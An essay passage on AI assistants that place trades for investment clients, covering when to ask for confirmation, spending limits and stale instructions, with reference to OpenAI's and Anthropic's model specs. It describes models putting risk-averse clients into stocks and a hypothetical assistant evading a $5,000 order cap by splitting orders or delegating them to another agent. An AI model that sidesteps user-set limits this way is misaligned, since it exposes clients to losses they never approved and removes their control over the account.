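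These documents describe the companies' aims. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Several companies' models probably fell short of these aims when a warning about noise led them to put clients who had refused all risk into stocks.

### When the assistant places the order

A client can catch an adviser's mistake before acting on it, but loses that chance when an assistant makes the trade itself. Suppose the assistant misreads one instruction in 20, and each misreading costs $20,000 if nobody notices. If clients review its work first and let 39% of the errors through, as participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment did, the expected loss per instruction is 0.05 × 0.39 × $20,000, or $390. If the assistant acts without showing anyone, the expected loss is 0.05 × $20,000, or $1,000.

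The obvious remedy is to ask before acting, but not before every action. OpenAI (2025) told its models to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects a model acting for someone to fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling side effects. Anthropic similarly wants Claude to keep working where it can, and considers the moment just before a potentially destructive action the best time to stop for confirmation.

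The assistant doesn't need to ask the bold client which of two nearly identical index funds to buy, but it should confirm before moving all $180,000, because the client may have meant only this month's $500. A useful confirmation states the amount, what the assistant will buy, and how much the client could lose in a bad year. "Proceed with your investment plan?" is too vague, because the client would say yes whichever amount they meant.

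Clients who aren't watching also depend on limits they set in advance. If the bold client allows orders of up to $5,000, an assistant could still defeat the limit by placing 36 of them and moving everything. Mowshowitz reports that the new Spec bars GPT from getting around restrictions through delegation or indirect action, so it shouldn't hand the extra orders to another agent either. It should also treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation. Otherwise, an assistant that mistook a live account for a practice one could trade carelessly.

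OpenAI's revision of the Spec moved the control of side effects from the highest level of authority to one that users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though it may make little practical difference. The bold client can now say, "Don't check with me about each trade," which is a reasonable thing to want. The assistant may then skip the questions, but if it also treats this as permission to take any risk, it makes the same mistake as the model that chose a train for a user who had only asked for short answers.

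An old instruction can harm the client even when the assistant carries it out perfectly. Suppose the bold client, at 61, tells the assistant to keep 95% of their money in stocks. Two years later they retire with $171,000 in stocks and $9,000 in cash, which covers nine months of spending. Then stocks fall by 40%, leaving the client with $102,600 in stocks, about 92% of the total. To get back to 95%, the assistant has to spend $3,420 of the cash on more stocks, which leaves less than six months of living expenses.

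The client did ask for that, but they were earning $60,000 a year at the time and didn't need the cash. A human adviser in Canada who learned that the client had retired would have to update the client's information. An assistant can do something similar by noting which facts an instruction depends on, such as a salary, and checking with the client when one of them changes. If it can't reach the client, it should leave the $9,000 alone for now, since the client can still buy the stocks tomorrow.
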